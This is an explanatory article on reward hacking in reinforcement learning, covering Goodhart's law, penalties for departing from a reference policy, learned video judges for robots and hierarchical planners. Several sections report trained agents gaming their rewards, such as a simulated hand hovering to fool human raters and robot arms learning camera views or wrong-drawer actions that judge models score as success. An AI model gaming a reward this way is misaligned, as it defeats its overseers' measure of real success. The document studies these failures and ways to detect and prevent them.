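Most of the proxies correlated strongly with the true reward, even after training, but average speed at the merge correlated negatively with it over runs of the learned controllers. *Correlated Proxies* reports a positive correlation when all the cars drove as people do, because higher average speeds went with shorter journeys. These findings can both be right, because the correlation between two rewards depends on the behaviour over which it is measured.

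Pan and colleagues also tested three ways to detect bad controllers without access to the true reward. Each detector compared a controller's actions with those of a controller that people had checked. Its score was how often it rated a random bad controller as more suspicious than a random good one, so guessing would score 50%. A detector based on the average difference in actions scored 88.9% at a highway bottleneck but 45.2% in the Covid simulation. One based on the range of the differences scored 88.1% for Covid but 57.1% in one of the merging tests. Each of the three scored below 60% on at least one of the five tests, so none was reliable on its own.

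### The geometry of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains geometrically why the true reward often rises at first and then falls as optimisation gets stronger. Each reward is again a slope of constant steepness over the space of visit counts, and that space has edges because time and physics limit what any policy can do.

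The restocking robot shows how this works. Suppose that in an hour it makes s slow attempts (90 seconds each, 80% successful) and f fast ones (60 seconds each, 60% successful). With one proxy point per success, and failures that cost the owner as much as successes bring in, the totals and the time limit are

proxy = 0.8s + 0.6f

true value = 0.6s + 0.2f

90s + 60f ≤ 3,600 seconds

The two slopes are only about 18 degrees apart. If an idle robot moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest, it adds attempts of both types, and the true value rises too. Once the hour is full, it can raise the proxy only by replacing slow attempts with fast ones. Giving up two slow attempts makes room for three fast ones, which raises the proxy by 0.2 and lowers the true value by 0.6.

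| Stage | Slow attempts | Fast attempts | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hour just full | 26.7 | 20 | 33.3 | 20 |
| Highest proxy | 0 | 60 | 36 | 12 |
| Highest true value | 40 | 0 | 32 | 24 |

Gaining the last 2.7 points of proxy reward reduced the true value to the owner by 8 points. In larger problems, training meets many such edges and changes direction at each one, and any new direction can reduce the true reward. The risk grows as training continues, because each new direction gains less proxy reward than the one before. The risk is lower when the angle between the two rewards is small.

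In the same example, a small increase in the success rate of fast attempts can abruptly change which policy training selects. If fast attempts succeeded 53% of the time, 60 of them would earn 31.8 points, less than the 32 from slow ones, so full training would settle on the slow policy, which is worth 24 to the owner. At 54%, the fast attempts would earn 32.4 points, and full training would settle on the fast policy, which is worth only 4.8 to her.

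Karwowski and colleagues tested how often the true reward rises and then falls in small simulated worlds, such as grids and trees, with randomly drawn rewards. This happened in 19.3% of their experiments. The effect therefore isn't limited to a few contrived examples, but the figure isn't an estimate for real robots, whose rewards are designed for a purpose.

### Stopping before the true reward falls

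If developers know that the true reward's slope lies within some angle θ of the proxy's, they can work out when to stop. Let φ be the angle between the direction in which the policy is changing and the proxy's slope. In the worst case, the true slope makes an angle of φ + θ with that direction, and the true reward falls if this exceeds 90 degrees. That is the same as cos φ < sin θ. Since cos φ is the proxy gain per unit of change in the visit counts, divided by the steepness of the proxy, the rule is to stop when

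proxy gain / change in visit counts < sin θ × steepness of the proxy

In the shop, the steepness is √(0.8² + 0.6²) = 1 and the sine of 18 degrees is about 0.31, so the threshold is about 0.31. The proxy rises by 1 per unit until the hour is full, then by only about 0.055. That is below the threshold, so the rule stops training at a true value of 20. If the developers wrongly believed that the angle was at most 3 degrees, the threshold would be 0.052, and training would continue to the fast policy.

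In the experiments by Karwowski and colleagues, the rule prevented every drop but lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. It loses reward because it stops as soon as any reward within the angle θ could fall, even if the true reward would have kept rising. The loss was smaller when θ was small.

θ is hard to find because it is the angle to a reward that nobody has written down. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating it with a laborious but reliable check, such as expert judgement. An estimate that is too high only makes training stop too soon, but one that is too low can give a result as bad as having no stopping rule. The method also needs the visit counts, which in a large environment take a lot of work to estimate and are noisy.

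### A small average error can hide a large loss

Developers often train a model to predict the reward from examples that people have scored, then check its average error on similar examples. The owner cares about regret, which is how much less true reward the trained policy earns than the best possible policy. A low average error doesn't guarantee low regret.

Suppose the shop has 1,000 scored attempts. In 999 of them, the robot behaves normally and the model's prediction is off by 0.01. In the other, the robot lays a jar on its side across the front of the shelf, which hides the gap. The owner would score this −1, but the model predicts +1. The average error is (999 × 0.01 + 2) / 1,000, or about 0.012. If a slow attempt is worth 0.6 on average, training will still produce a robot that lays every jar on its side, because that has the highest predicted reward. The regret is then 1.6 per attempt,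 more than 130 times the average error.

If a behaviour makes up a fraction p of the examples, an average error of ε guarantees only that the error on that behaviour is at most ε / p. Here that limit is 0.012 / 0.001 = 12, which is useless because scores run only from −1 to 1. If the examples include every behaviour, a low enough average error does limit the regret, but how low it must be depends on the rarest behaviour. Collecting another million ordinary attempts wouldn't help much unless the model also learned to score the unusual ones.

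*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes a related problem in generative models. It splits a learned reward into two parts:

r = αq + (1 − α)s

Suppose the reward is αq + (1 − α)s, where q is the true chance that people will accept an output, s is an irrelevant feature that happened to earn credit in the training data, and α is 0.7. An output with a 0.8 chance of acceptance and none of the irrelevant feature earns 0.56. An output with a 0.6 chance and the full feature earns 0.42 + 0.3 = 0.72, so training favours the worse output. The paper constructs a two-output case in which training lowers the acceptance rate even though the reward looked predictive beforehand.

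### Staying near a reference policy

If a proxy is reliable only on familiar behaviour, one remedy is to penalise a policy for moving away from it. *Correlated Proxies* makes this precise. The true and proxy rewards have correlation r under a reference policy if

r = average of [(proxy − its mean) / its standard deviation] × [(true − its mean) / its standard deviation]

where the average is over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. A learned reward that predicts well on this behaviour will normally qualify. The definition places no limit on how wrong the proxy can be in places the reference policy never goes, which is where stranded cars and sideways jars are found.

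Chatbot developers commonly penalise a model for choosing different actions from the reference policy. This penalty can fail when actions have lasting effects. Suppose a shop sells 100 jars a day and the reference policy is its manager's, which is to order 100 a day. A planner that orders 95 differs little from the manager on any single day, but if the shop starts with 100 spare jars, it runs out after 20 days, which never happens under the manager's policy. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that often gave slightly less insulin than the reference led to glucose levels far outside the healthy range.

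*Correlated Proxies* therefore penalises differences in how often the two policies visit each state and take each action there. If μ is the share of visits under the new policy and μ₀ the share under the reference policy, the difference is

χ² = Σ μ² / μ₀ − 1

and training maximises

expected proxy reward − σ√(1 − r²) × √χ²

where σ is the proxy's standard deviation under the reference policy. A weaker correlation means a larger penalty.

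Suppose that under the manager's method the robot spends 1% of its time hurrying in the stockroom, where no camera counts breakages. Let r be 0.8, so that √(1 − r²) is 0.6. If a new planner raises that share to 2%, the penalty is 0.06 standard deviations of the proxy. If the planner raises the share to 50%, the penalty is 2.95 standard deviations, and hurrying in the stockroom would have to bring in a lot of reward to outweigh it.

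The researchers tested the method only in simulation. The figures below are medians of the true reward over five training runs, and values closer to zero are better.

| How the policy was obtained | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Blood glucose (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Proxy, penalty on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 |
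| Proxy, penalty on visited states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| Training on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

Each penalty prevented the collapse, but penalising actions gave no improvement over the reference policy in the pandemic and blood glucose tasks. Even the better penalty achieved less than half of the possible gain in the pandemic simulation. In traffic, a penalty on visited states alone scored −2.18, hardly better than the reference policy.

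These results also use the best strength for each type of penalty, which a developer couldn't choose this way without the true reward. Calculating a strength from the formula requires knowing r. The method guarantees an improvement only if the proxy gain exceeds the penalty and the new policy does only things that the reference policy sometimes does.

### Preparing for the worst correlated reward

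Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start from the same correlation but train the policy to do as well as possible under the worst reward that fits it. Rescale both rewards to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on the reference policy's behaviour. The true reward can then be written as

true = r × proxy + √(1 − r²) × rest

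where "rest" is everything the proxy misses. In the worst case, this remainder is lowest in exactly the places that the new policy visits more often. If p is the new policy's average proxy reward after rescaling, the true improvement over the reference policy is at least

r × p − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − p²)

Subtracting p² removes the penalty for the part of the behaviour change that shows up as proxy gain. Suppose r is 0.6 and a new planner raises the proxy by 1 standard deviation. If χ² is 1.25, the lower limit on the improvement is 0.6 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2. If the planner has to change behaviour much more for the same gain, so that χ² is 5, the lower limit is 0.6 − 0.8 × 2 = −1, and the owner may be worse off than with the manager's method.

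Liu and colleagues used the same five simulated settings as *Correlated Proxies*. In each setting, they trained policies for several values of r and kept the policy with the best worst-case return, a choice that doesn't require the true reward. The chosen values were 0.3 for traffic, 0.4 for the chatbot and the tomato-watering robot, 0.7 for the pandemic and 0.9 for blood glucose. The team acknowledges that there is no principled way to find the best r.

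Their method had the highest worst-case return and was competitive on the true reward. In the traffic and pandemic tasks, they also scored the finished policies on 1,000 randomly drawn rewards at each of several correlations. Their method had the highest average and the least variation over a wide range of correlations. The worst-case result is less impressive because the method maximises worst-case return. The worst-case figures also exclude runs that reached states or actions the reference policy never visited, where no correlation limits the reward and the worst case therefore has no lower bound. They reported the frequency of these visits separately.

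Some of the benefit came from better engineering. Both methods use a second neural network to estimate how far the policy has moved from the reference, and the earlier implementation had trained this network too little. When Liu and colleagues trained it for longer, the older method also did better in the worst case and visited unfamiliar places far less often.

A second version of the method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and acceleration. It reports the weights under which the policy does worst, which developers can use to find weak points in the proxy. This version performed worse when the true reward contained features that were missing from training. A shop that left stockroom breakages off its list would therefore get no warning about them.

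### Discounting rewards that look uncertain

Another approach is to trust a reward less when estimates of it disagree. In Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, an agent keeps five separate value estimates and receives reward scores from three simulated human annotators. It ranks actions by

average value estimate / (1 + λ(0.5σₘ + 0.5σₕ))

where σₘ measures the disagreement among the value estimates, σₕ the disagreement among the annotators, and λ the strength of the discount. With λ at 1, an action with an estimated value of 8 and both disagreements at 2 scores 8 / 3 = 2.7. A less promising action with a value of 5 and disagreements of 0.2 scores 5 / 1.2 = 4.2, so the agent chooses it.

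The main test was a simulated 10-by-10 grid with a goal and three traps, which gave a reward but harmed the true objective. Over the last 100 training episodes, a standard value-learning program visited the traps 4,289.5 times on average, and the discounting agent visited them 274 times, or 93.6% less often. Three training methods that are more cautious than the standard one made between 4,301 and 4,367 visits. These methods limit how much a policy changes or how optimistic its estimates are, but they still treat the reward as correct.

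On a smaller grid, Singha removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. The baseline made 16.2 trap visits. Measuring the annotators' disagreement and the value estimates' disagreement, without discounting by either, reduced this only to 13.5. Visits fell to 9 when the method discounted by the annotators' disagreement alone, to 4 when it discounted by the value estimates' disagreement alone, and to about 0 when it discounted by both.

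The paper is a single-author preprint, and some of its figures conflict. Another table gives 141 and 10 trap visits for a 10-by-10 grid with three traps. On the smaller grid, the paper reports a gap of 3.2 between the discounting agent's observed and true returns, but their averages, 9.1 and −4.0, differ by 13.1. That true return is much better than the baseline's −19.8 but still negative, so avoiding the trap didn't make the agent good at the task.

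The method assumes that large reward errors occur only where annotators disagree. Singha built this into the experiment by programming one annotator to give the traps erratic scores, which guaranteed disagreement there. But real reviewers can all make the same mistake. If three people watch the shop's video and see a full row of jars along the front of the shelf, they may all give it top marks, and the formula will then barely discount the reward, even though the space behind the jars is empty.

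## When a learned model decides whether the robot succeeded

People who judge a robot from the same camera angle can all make the same mistake. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots by asking people which of two short clips showed better behaviour. A simulated hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, which looked like a grasp to the people rating the clips. The researchers fixed the problem by adding lines to the scene to make depth easier to see.

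Many developers now use a learned model instead of human raters to judge success, and it can make the same kind of mistake. In a simulator, a program can look up exactly how far a drawer has moved. A shop has no such record, so either a person watches each attempt or a model scores the camera images. *CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used 5,040 attempts in a single training run. That is a lot of video for a person to label, and a fleet that learns from success labels would need even more.

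### From a video to a reward

*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to score a robot's attempt from 1 to 5, given the instruction and a video of the whole attempt. A score of 1 means nothing relevant changed, and 5 means the robot met every requirement. The robot receives its reward once, at the end of the attempt. In simulation, robots learned much more slowly from a model that predicted only success or failure than from one that predicted progress. Five levels of progress worked about as well as a continuous scale.

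Other judges score the robot while it is still moving. In *Large Reward Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained three. The first compares two images and returns +1 or −1 depending on which is closer to the goal, the second estimates progress from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and the third decides whether the task is complete. Such models are too slow to score every movement, so the robot reuses the latest score for several steps.

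To avoid labelling images by hand, Wu and colleagues labelled each image by its position in the video. An image 30% of the way through a successful video counts as 30% progress. If a robot spends half the video reaching for a jar, the judge learns to rate the task as half done before the robot has touched the jar.

On new images, the progress judge's average error was 0.302, compared with 0.378 for the general model it was built from. A judge that always output 0.5 would have had an average error of only 0.27 if the test images were spread evenly over the eleven levels. But a robot could learn nothing from a constant score, whereas Wu and colleagues, who tested their own judge, report that its scores improved robots' performance in simulation and on all four real tasks they tried.

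Rewarding a robot for progress at every step can bring back the problem of badly chosen bonuses. If finishing ends the attempt, a robot that gets 0.9 points per step for holding a jar just above the shelf collects more points by waiting than by finishing. Robometer, a model that Liang and colleagues introduced in 2026, comes with a training recipe that avoids this, but only if the model can recognise success. Each step subtracts 1 point and adds the model's progress score, and the attempt ends once the estimated probability of success exceeds 0.6. A robot that waits at 0.9 therefore loses 0.1 points per step.

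### How often the scores are wrong

Lee and colleagues tested 22 models on 2,831 videos of real robots, with scores that people had checked. Their own judge, RoboReward 8B, had the lowest average error, 0.665 on the five-point scale. GPT-5 mini had an error of 0.691, GPT-5 0.811, Gemini 3 Pro 0.851 and the worst model 1.607. RoboReward had an advantage because the team had prepared its training videos in much the same way as the test videos, although no task description appeared in both sets. OpenAI and Google released their general-purpose models in 2025, so newer ones may make fewer mistakes.

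The averages don't show how widely the error varied between robots and scenes. GPT-5's error was 0.28 on videos from one laboratory and 1.37 on videos from another, so a shop owner would need to test a judge on videos from her own shop.

Lee and colleagues then used the scores to train a real robot arm that could already do each task occasionally. The figures are success rates over 20 trials.

| Source of the reward | Move a toy monkey onto a towel (real robot) | Open a drawer (real robot) |
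|---|---|---|
| No further training | 5% | 10% |
| Person watching each attempt | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

The robot trained with the more accurate judge performed better. The team found the same pattern in simulation, where judge accuracy and final performance correlated at 0.83. They conclude that a judge's accuracy on recorded videos is a useful guide to how well it will work in training.

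A judge's score can also change when somebody rewords the instruction. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, took 2,390 recorded attempts from the RoboReward benchmark and generated about nine rewordings of the instruction for each. They discarded a rewording if any of three language models flagged it as changing the meaning. They counted how often the same video received both a failing score (1 or 2) and a passing score (4 or 5).

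| Judge | Contradictory scores after swapping in synonyms | Contradictory scores after switching between action and result |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 48.3% | 60.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 15.3% | 30.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.1% | 16.4% |
| RoboReward 8B | 3.4% | 11.4% |

The last column covers rewordings such as changing "put the jar on the shelf" to "the jar is on the shelf". These rates count a video as contradictory if any two of its wordings get conflicting verdicts. A single rewording of this type changed GPT-5.1's verdict about 10% of the time. Larger models weren't reliably more consistent, and letting a model reason before it answered sometimes made it less consistent. An outside team obtained RoboReward's good result, but the videos came from the RoboReward developers' own benchmark.

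When picking the best of 20 attempts, judges with higher contradiction rates tended to pick worse ones. The correlation between the contradiction rate and the progress lost was 0.88 across 11 judges. Jeung and colleagues didn't train any robots on these scores.

A learning planner could make the problem worse because it writes its own subgoals. If the judge scores each attempt against the planner's wording, the planner can increase its reward by finding phrases that the judge scores highly, even if the robots perform no better. The developers could remove this incentive by giving the judge a fixed wording for each task.

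Averaging the scores over several rewordings reduced the contradictions but required more calls to the judge. Jeung and colleagues also trained a small model with a penalty for giving different scores to rewordings of the same instruction. Its contradiction rate fell from 20.0% to 5.7% on the hardest type of rewording. Much of that drop may come from ordinary training on robot videos, because RoboReward 4B, which starts from the same model but was trained without the penalty, had a rate of 8.6%.

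### Robots that learned to produce false successes

A wrong score does more damage once a robot can search for behavior that earns it. In *SOLE-R1*, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested this on 40 tasks, mostly in simulation. Each robot started with random movements and no demonstrations, and its only reward was a judge model's estimate of its progress. Robots trained with the team's own judge, also called SOLE-R1, reached at least 50% success on 24 tasks, compared with 7 tasks when GPT-5 was the judge and 5 when Gemini was.

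The team compared the highest progress each judge reported with what the robot had achieved. In many of the failures under GPT-5 and the Gemini models, reported progress was high while true success stayed near zero. The models mistook a hidden object for a lifted one, or a gripper close to an object for a grasp, and the robots learned to create those views, much as the 2017 hand had learned to mislead human raters.

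Schroeder and colleagues reviewed 100 attempts by hand and sorted the failures by main cause. False detections of success accounted for 42% of failures with GPT-5, 38% with Gemini 3 Pro and 9% with SOLE-R1. SOLE-R1 more often missed a brief event, such as a latch opening (34%, compared with 14% for GPT-5), so robots trained on it tended to get stuck with low scores. This is the better way to fail for a shop, because the owner can see from the scores that something is wrong.

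Training on failed attempts seems to be part of the reason. Robots exploited SOLE-R1 more often when it was trained without real failures. Most public robot videos show successes, so RoboReward made its own failures by pairing successful videos with instructions the robot hadn't followed, and by cutting videos short. Without these examples, the average error of its smaller judge rose from 0.845 to 1.450.

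When RoboReward or Robometer was the only reward in the SOLE-R1 tests, success was near zero on all but a few tasks. This doesn't contradict Lee and colleagues' results on the real arm, where training started from a robot that sometimes succeeded. But each team tested its own judge against competitors and found its own was best.

### Why successes and failures can rise together

Anyone who counted real successes would have noticed the problem in those failures. The problem is harder to notice when one kind of failure becomes more frequent along with real successes.

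A simple formula explains how this can happen. Suppose training maximises the judge's score minus a penalty for leaving the initial policy. For each possible outcome of an attempt, let q be its frequency before training, p its frequency after training and r its score. Training then maximises

Σ p × r − T × Σ p × ln(p / q)

The second sum is a standard measure of how far the new frequencies are from the old ones, and it is zero if nothing has changed. T, the temperature, sets the strength of the penalty, so a lower temperature means stronger optimisation.

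Now imagine moving a tiny amount of probability from one outcome to another. Each unit added to an outcome changes the total by r − T × ln(p / q) − T, and each unit removed changes it by the same amount in reverse. At the best policy, no such move can improve the total, so this quantity must be equal for all outcomes. The final T is the same for every outcome anyway, which leaves

r − T × ln(p / q) = c

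for some constant c. Solving for p gives p = q × exp((r − c) / T). The constant only makes the frequencies add up to 100%, so

new frequency is proportional to old frequency × exp(score / temperature)

Suppose a robot has to open the middle of three drawers. Before training, it succeeds 20% of the time, opens a wrong drawer 15% of the time, and fails in some other way, usually by opening nothing, 65% of the time. The judge scores these outcomes 0.9, 0.85 and 0.2, and the temperature is 0.2.

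| Outcome | Before | Score | exp(score / 0.2) | Before × exp | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right drawer | 20% | 0.9 | 90.0 | 18.0 | 59% |
| Wrong drawer | 15% | 0.85 | 70.1 | 10.5 | 35% |
| Other failure | 65% | 0.2 | 2.7 | 1.8 | 6% |

The robot now succeeds nearly three times as often, but it also opens the wrong drawer more than twice as often, even though the judge scored the right drawer higher. Both outcomes have replaced attempts that achieved almost nothing.

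As optimisation gets stronger, an outcome becomes more frequent while its score is above the current average. That average starts at 0.44, so the robot initially opens both the right and the wrong drawer more often. When the temperature falls to about 0.2, the average reaches 0.85, the wrong drawer's score. The robot then opens the wrong drawer less often as optimisation gets stronger still. If the judge gave the wrong drawer 0.95 instead, stronger optimisation would eventually push the success rate towards zero. At a temperature of 0.2, the robot would open the right drawer 49% of the time and the wrong one 47%. At 0.02, it would open the right drawer 10% of the time and the wrong one 90%.

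The formula only changes how often each outcome of the initial policy occurs. Real training can also create new behaviour, so the formula predicts the direction of a change better than its size.

### The wrong drawer, in simulation and on a real arm

CriticHack tests this prediction on executors, with no planner above them. In its main task, a simulated arm has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 millimetres. The upper drawer is already partly open, and an attempt counts as a wrong-object failure if the robot fails the task and pulls the upper drawer out more than 20 millimetres further. Luo and colleagues measured these failures in the simulator, so their count doesn't depend on either of the judges they tested, Robometer and RoboReward 8B, which other teams had developed.

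The researchers trained a control from the same initial policy, with the same method and training budget, using the simulator's true measure of how far the middle drawer had opened as the reward. They ran three to five training runs per reward and tested each policy on 512 starting conditions. They then tested some of the policies on a real Franka Research 3 arm without further training, running 120 trials per reward.

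| Reward used in training | Success (simulation) | Wrong drawer (simulation) | Success (real robot) | Wrong drawer (real robot) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (initial policy) | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| RoboReward 8B | 23.1% | 25.7% | not tested | not tested |
| True drawer opening | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |

Training on either judge's scores raised success but also made the robot open the wrong drawer much more often. Training on the true opening raised success by at least as much and left the wrong-drawer rate almost unchanged, so the judges' scores probably caused the increase. On the real arm, the wrong-drawer rate was 14.2 percentage points higher with Robometer than with the control, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25 points. There were too few real trials to show whether the two rewards differed in success.

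Robometer's recipe with a penalty for each step didn't help. In a related set of drawer attempts, its success test passed 89% of the failures in which the robot opened the wrong drawer, but only 73% of the true successes. It also passed the failures earlier, at step 236 of 300 on average, compared with step 295 for the successes. A robot that opened the wrong drawer therefore received fewer step penalties.

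The team also repeated the experiment with a different initial policy and drawer layout. Over five training runs, 302 attempts that had failed in other ways became successes and 189 became wrong-drawer failures, which is the pattern the formula predicts.

In a more restricted form of training, the program could only choose among 24 fixed patterns of starting noise for the robot's movements. Training on Robometer's scores then made the robot perform worse, as the formula predicts for a judge that gives higher scores to the wrong drawer. In one run, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54 out of 64 attempts, and successes fell from 12 to 4.

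### How a good accuracy score hid the fault

A common way to test a judge is to measure how often it scores a random success above a random failure. Guessing would give 50%. On the initial policy's attempts, Robometer scored the success higher 85% of the time, which sounds good enough for training.

Of the 424 failures, however, only 72 were wrong-drawer failures, or 17%. Robometer ranked successes above those only 53.9% of the time. It ranked successes above the other failures 91.4% of the time, and since these made up 83% of the total, they determined the result:

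0.17 × 53.9% + 0.83 × 91.4% ≈ 85%

A judge can therefore do well on this test by recognising attempts in which little happened. Any average over recorded attempts has the same problem, including the average error in the RoboReward benchmark. Training makes the problem worse because it replaces easy failures with ones the judge can't tell from success.

Luo and colleagues also rescored the same videos with different instructions. When the instruction was to pick up a cup, Robometer's scores fell almost to zero, so it could distinguish opening a drawer from a different type of task. When the instruction was to open the top drawer, it still gave higher scores to robots that had opened the middle one. Subtracting the score for the wrong instruction from the score for the right one didn't fix the ranking. According to Luo and colleagues, Robometer's developers had already found that RoboReward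 gave high scores to robots that acted on the wrong object, and the drawer tests show the same fault in Robometer.

### Predicting the failure before training

The formula also provides a test that needs only the initial policy. The developers collect one batch of attempts from that policy, sort them into successes, wrong-object failures and other failures, and have the judge score them all. If wrong-object failures score above the average of the attempts they could replace, training will probably make them more frequent. In the drawer task, they could replace any attempt, so the relevant average is the one for all attempts. Robometer gave wrong-object failures 0.61 on average, compared with 0.32 for all attempts, so the test predicts that these failures will increase.

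A second task shows why it matters which attempts are replaced. The simulated robot had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a second cube nearby as a decoy. The initial policy mostly chose a cube by its position, so stacks with the decoy replaced stacks with the red cube. The scores to compare are therefore those of these two outcomes. Robometer also tended to score stacks higher when the cube came from the second position, whichever cube it was.

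Luo and colleagues wrote down a prediction for each of three arrangements before training:

| Arrangement | Prediction | Decoy stacked before training (simulation) | Decoy stacked after training (simulation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly red decoy in the second position | More decoy stacks | 20% | 69% |
| Red cube in the second position, nearly red decoy in the first | No increase | 18% | 0% |
| Decoy in the second position, sometimes blue and sometimes nearly red | No increase | 18% | 0% |

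In the third arrangement, Robometer could tell the blue cube from the red one. The policy learned a single preference based on position, which also worked when the decoy was nearly red. Training on true success removed the decoy stacks in the first arrangement, so the task itself didn't cause the increase.

The test gave the right answer in all nine of the team's main studies, and the team made seven of the nine predictions before training. However, the studies cover only two tasks, and one team ran them all. The test took between 120 and 512 attempts, few enough for a shop owner to sort the videos by hand. She would have to think of the wrong-object category first, because any failure that nobody has listed would again be hidden in the average.

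### Putting the other objects back

Attempts that open the wrong drawer score well because something in the picture moved in the way the instruction described. Luo and colleagues removed that source of reward by resetting part of the scene after each simulated attempt. They returned every object that the instruction didn't name to its starting position, rendered the images again and gave them to the same judge. If the robot had opened the upper drawer instead of the middle one, the new images showed the upper drawer in its original position and the middle one still shut.

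Robometer's average score for wrong-drawer failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, while its average score for successes stayed almost the same. After training on the new scores, the simulated robot succeeded 31.3% of the time and opened the wrong drawer 16.0% of the time, about the same as with the true reward. On the real arm, the figures were 18.3% and 10.8%. In the stacking arrangement that had gone wrong, success rose from 19% to 82% and the decoy stacks disappeared. Re-rendering the images without moving anything back didn't help.

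A simpler rule, which gave no reward if any other object had moved by more than a millimetre, failed badly on the drawers. The initial policy had nudged another drawer in 85 of its 88 successes, so the rule took away the reward for nearly all of them. Success fell to 25 of 512 attempts.

The repair needs no labels, but it does need a simulator that records every object's position and a list of the objects each instruction names. A robot learning in a real shop can't put the jars back and film the attempt again, so developers could instead train a small model to recognise success from labelled attempts. Luo and colleagues did this with 384 labelled drawer attempts, some from robots that had already trained on a judge's scores. Training robots with this model raised success by 15.8 percentage points in simulation, with no increase in wrong-drawer failures.

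Putting objects back also hides accidental damage. If a restocking robot places the tomato sauce correctly but knocks over the honey, the new images show the honey standing upright, and the robot receives the full score. A shop that trained its robots this way would need a separate penalty for breakages, based on the original images.

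## How planner and executors distort each other's learning

Even if the judge never made a mistake, the planner could learn to assign the wrong jobs. Suppose a shop robot can do two jobs. Straightening the jars on a shelf takes 2 minutes, succeeds 95% of the time and is worth 1 point to the owner. Refilling an empty shelf from the stockroom takes 6 minutes, succeeds 60% of the time and is worth 10 points.

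| Job | Completed jobs per minute | Value per minute |
|---|---|---|
| Straighten jars | 0.95 / 2 = 0.475 | 0.475 × 1 = 0.475 |
| Refill a shelf | 0.60 / 6 = 0.1 | 0.1 × 10 = 1.0 |

A planner that gets a reward of 1 for each completed job will send the robot to straighten jars all day. Straightening is worth 28.5 points an hour to the owner, while refilling shelves would be worth 60. Training the robot to refill better wouldn't change the planner's choice, because even a robot that never failed would complete only 0.17 refills a minute, which is fewer than the straightening jobs it could complete. Refilling is worth more to the owner as long as it succeeds more than about 29% of the time.

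The planner's choice also affects what the robot learns. A robot that only straightens jars gets no practice at refilling, and if the developers retrain it on its own log, it may get worse, like the executor that Hu and colleagues trained on a single instruction. The planner would then be even less likely to assign a refill.

Giving the robot 10 points for a refill and 1 for straightening solves the problem in this example. But someone has to set a reward for every job, and the right reward depends on the state of the shop. For example, straightening a shelf should earn nothing if the robot did it five minutes ago.

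### When the same subgoal leads to a different result

The planner's experience goes out of date whenever the robot's control policy changes. Suppose the log contains 200 attempts at placing glass jars on the top shelf, and the old policy succeeded in 50 of them. The developers then install a new policy that succeeds 80% of the time. After 50 more attempts, 40 of them successful, the log contains 90 successes in 250 attempts. A planner that learns from the whole log will estimate the success rate at 36%, less than half the true figure.

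Researchers call this non-stationarity, or the moving-target problem. The target can move even between updates. Levy, Platt and colleagues (2017) point out in *Learning Multi-Level Hierarchies with Hindsight* that a learning robot adds random variation to its movements, so the same subgoal can lead to different places on different attempts.

The developers could throw the log away after every update and collect a new one. This would keep the data current, but physical attempts are slow and sometimes break things, so several teams have looked for ways to keep using old logs.

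### Rewriting the subgoal in an old record

*Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Nachum, Lee and colleagues, 2018) introduces HIRO, a method tested on a simulated four-legged robot. At fixed intervals, the planner issues a subgoal, a desired change in the position of the robot's body and limbs. The executor's reward is minus the distance between the position it reaches and the desired one. The record of each interval contains the starting state, the subgoal, the executor's movements, the planner's reward and the final state.

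When the planner later trains on that record, HIRO replaces the subgoal and leaves the rest alone. It looks for the subgoal that would make the current executor most likely to repeat the recorded movements. There are ten candidates: the original subgoal, the change in position that actually occurred, and eight random variations on that change. For each candidate, HIRO calculates

Σ ‖aᵢ − μ(sᵢ, gᵢ)‖²

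where aᵢ is the recorded movement at step i, and μ(sᵢ, gᵢ) is the movement that the current executor would make in the same state if it were pursuing the candidate. HIRO keeps the candidate with the smallest sum.

Suppose the planner once told a robot to push a trolley 4 metres, and the robot pushed it only 2. The robot's new policy pushes trolleys a quarter further than instructed. Treating each push as a single movement, three of the candidates compare as follows:

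| Candidate subgoal | Push under the new policy | Difference from the recorded push |
|---|---|---|
| 4 m (original) | 5 m | 3 m |
| 2 m (what happened) | 2.5 m | 0.5 m |
| 1.5 m (random variation) | 1.875 m | 0.125 m |

HIRO would rewrite the record to show an instruction to push the trolley 1.5 metres and a resulting movement of 2 metres. The new policy would respond to that instruction in nearly the same way, so the planner can learn from the rewritten record.

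Averaged over ten training runs, HIRO succeeded 99% of the time when the simulated robot had to walk round a U-shaped corridor, 92% when it had to push a block out of its way, and 66% when it had to push a block into a gap to use as a bridge. The best rates among the earlier methods, which the team had adapted to these navigation tasks, were 16%, 56% and 7%.

Much of that advantage came from other parts of the design. Without the correction, the system still did quite well on the easier tasks and was clearly worse only on the two tasks with blocks. Nachum and colleagues also tried training the executor first and then freezing it, so that the planner no longer had to adapt to a changing executor. This did worse than HIRO on the navigation tasks, where the robot needs different movements at different stages. But it did better than HIRO on a simpler task of collecting apples and avoiding bombs,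 and the team concluded that its correction was still imperfect.

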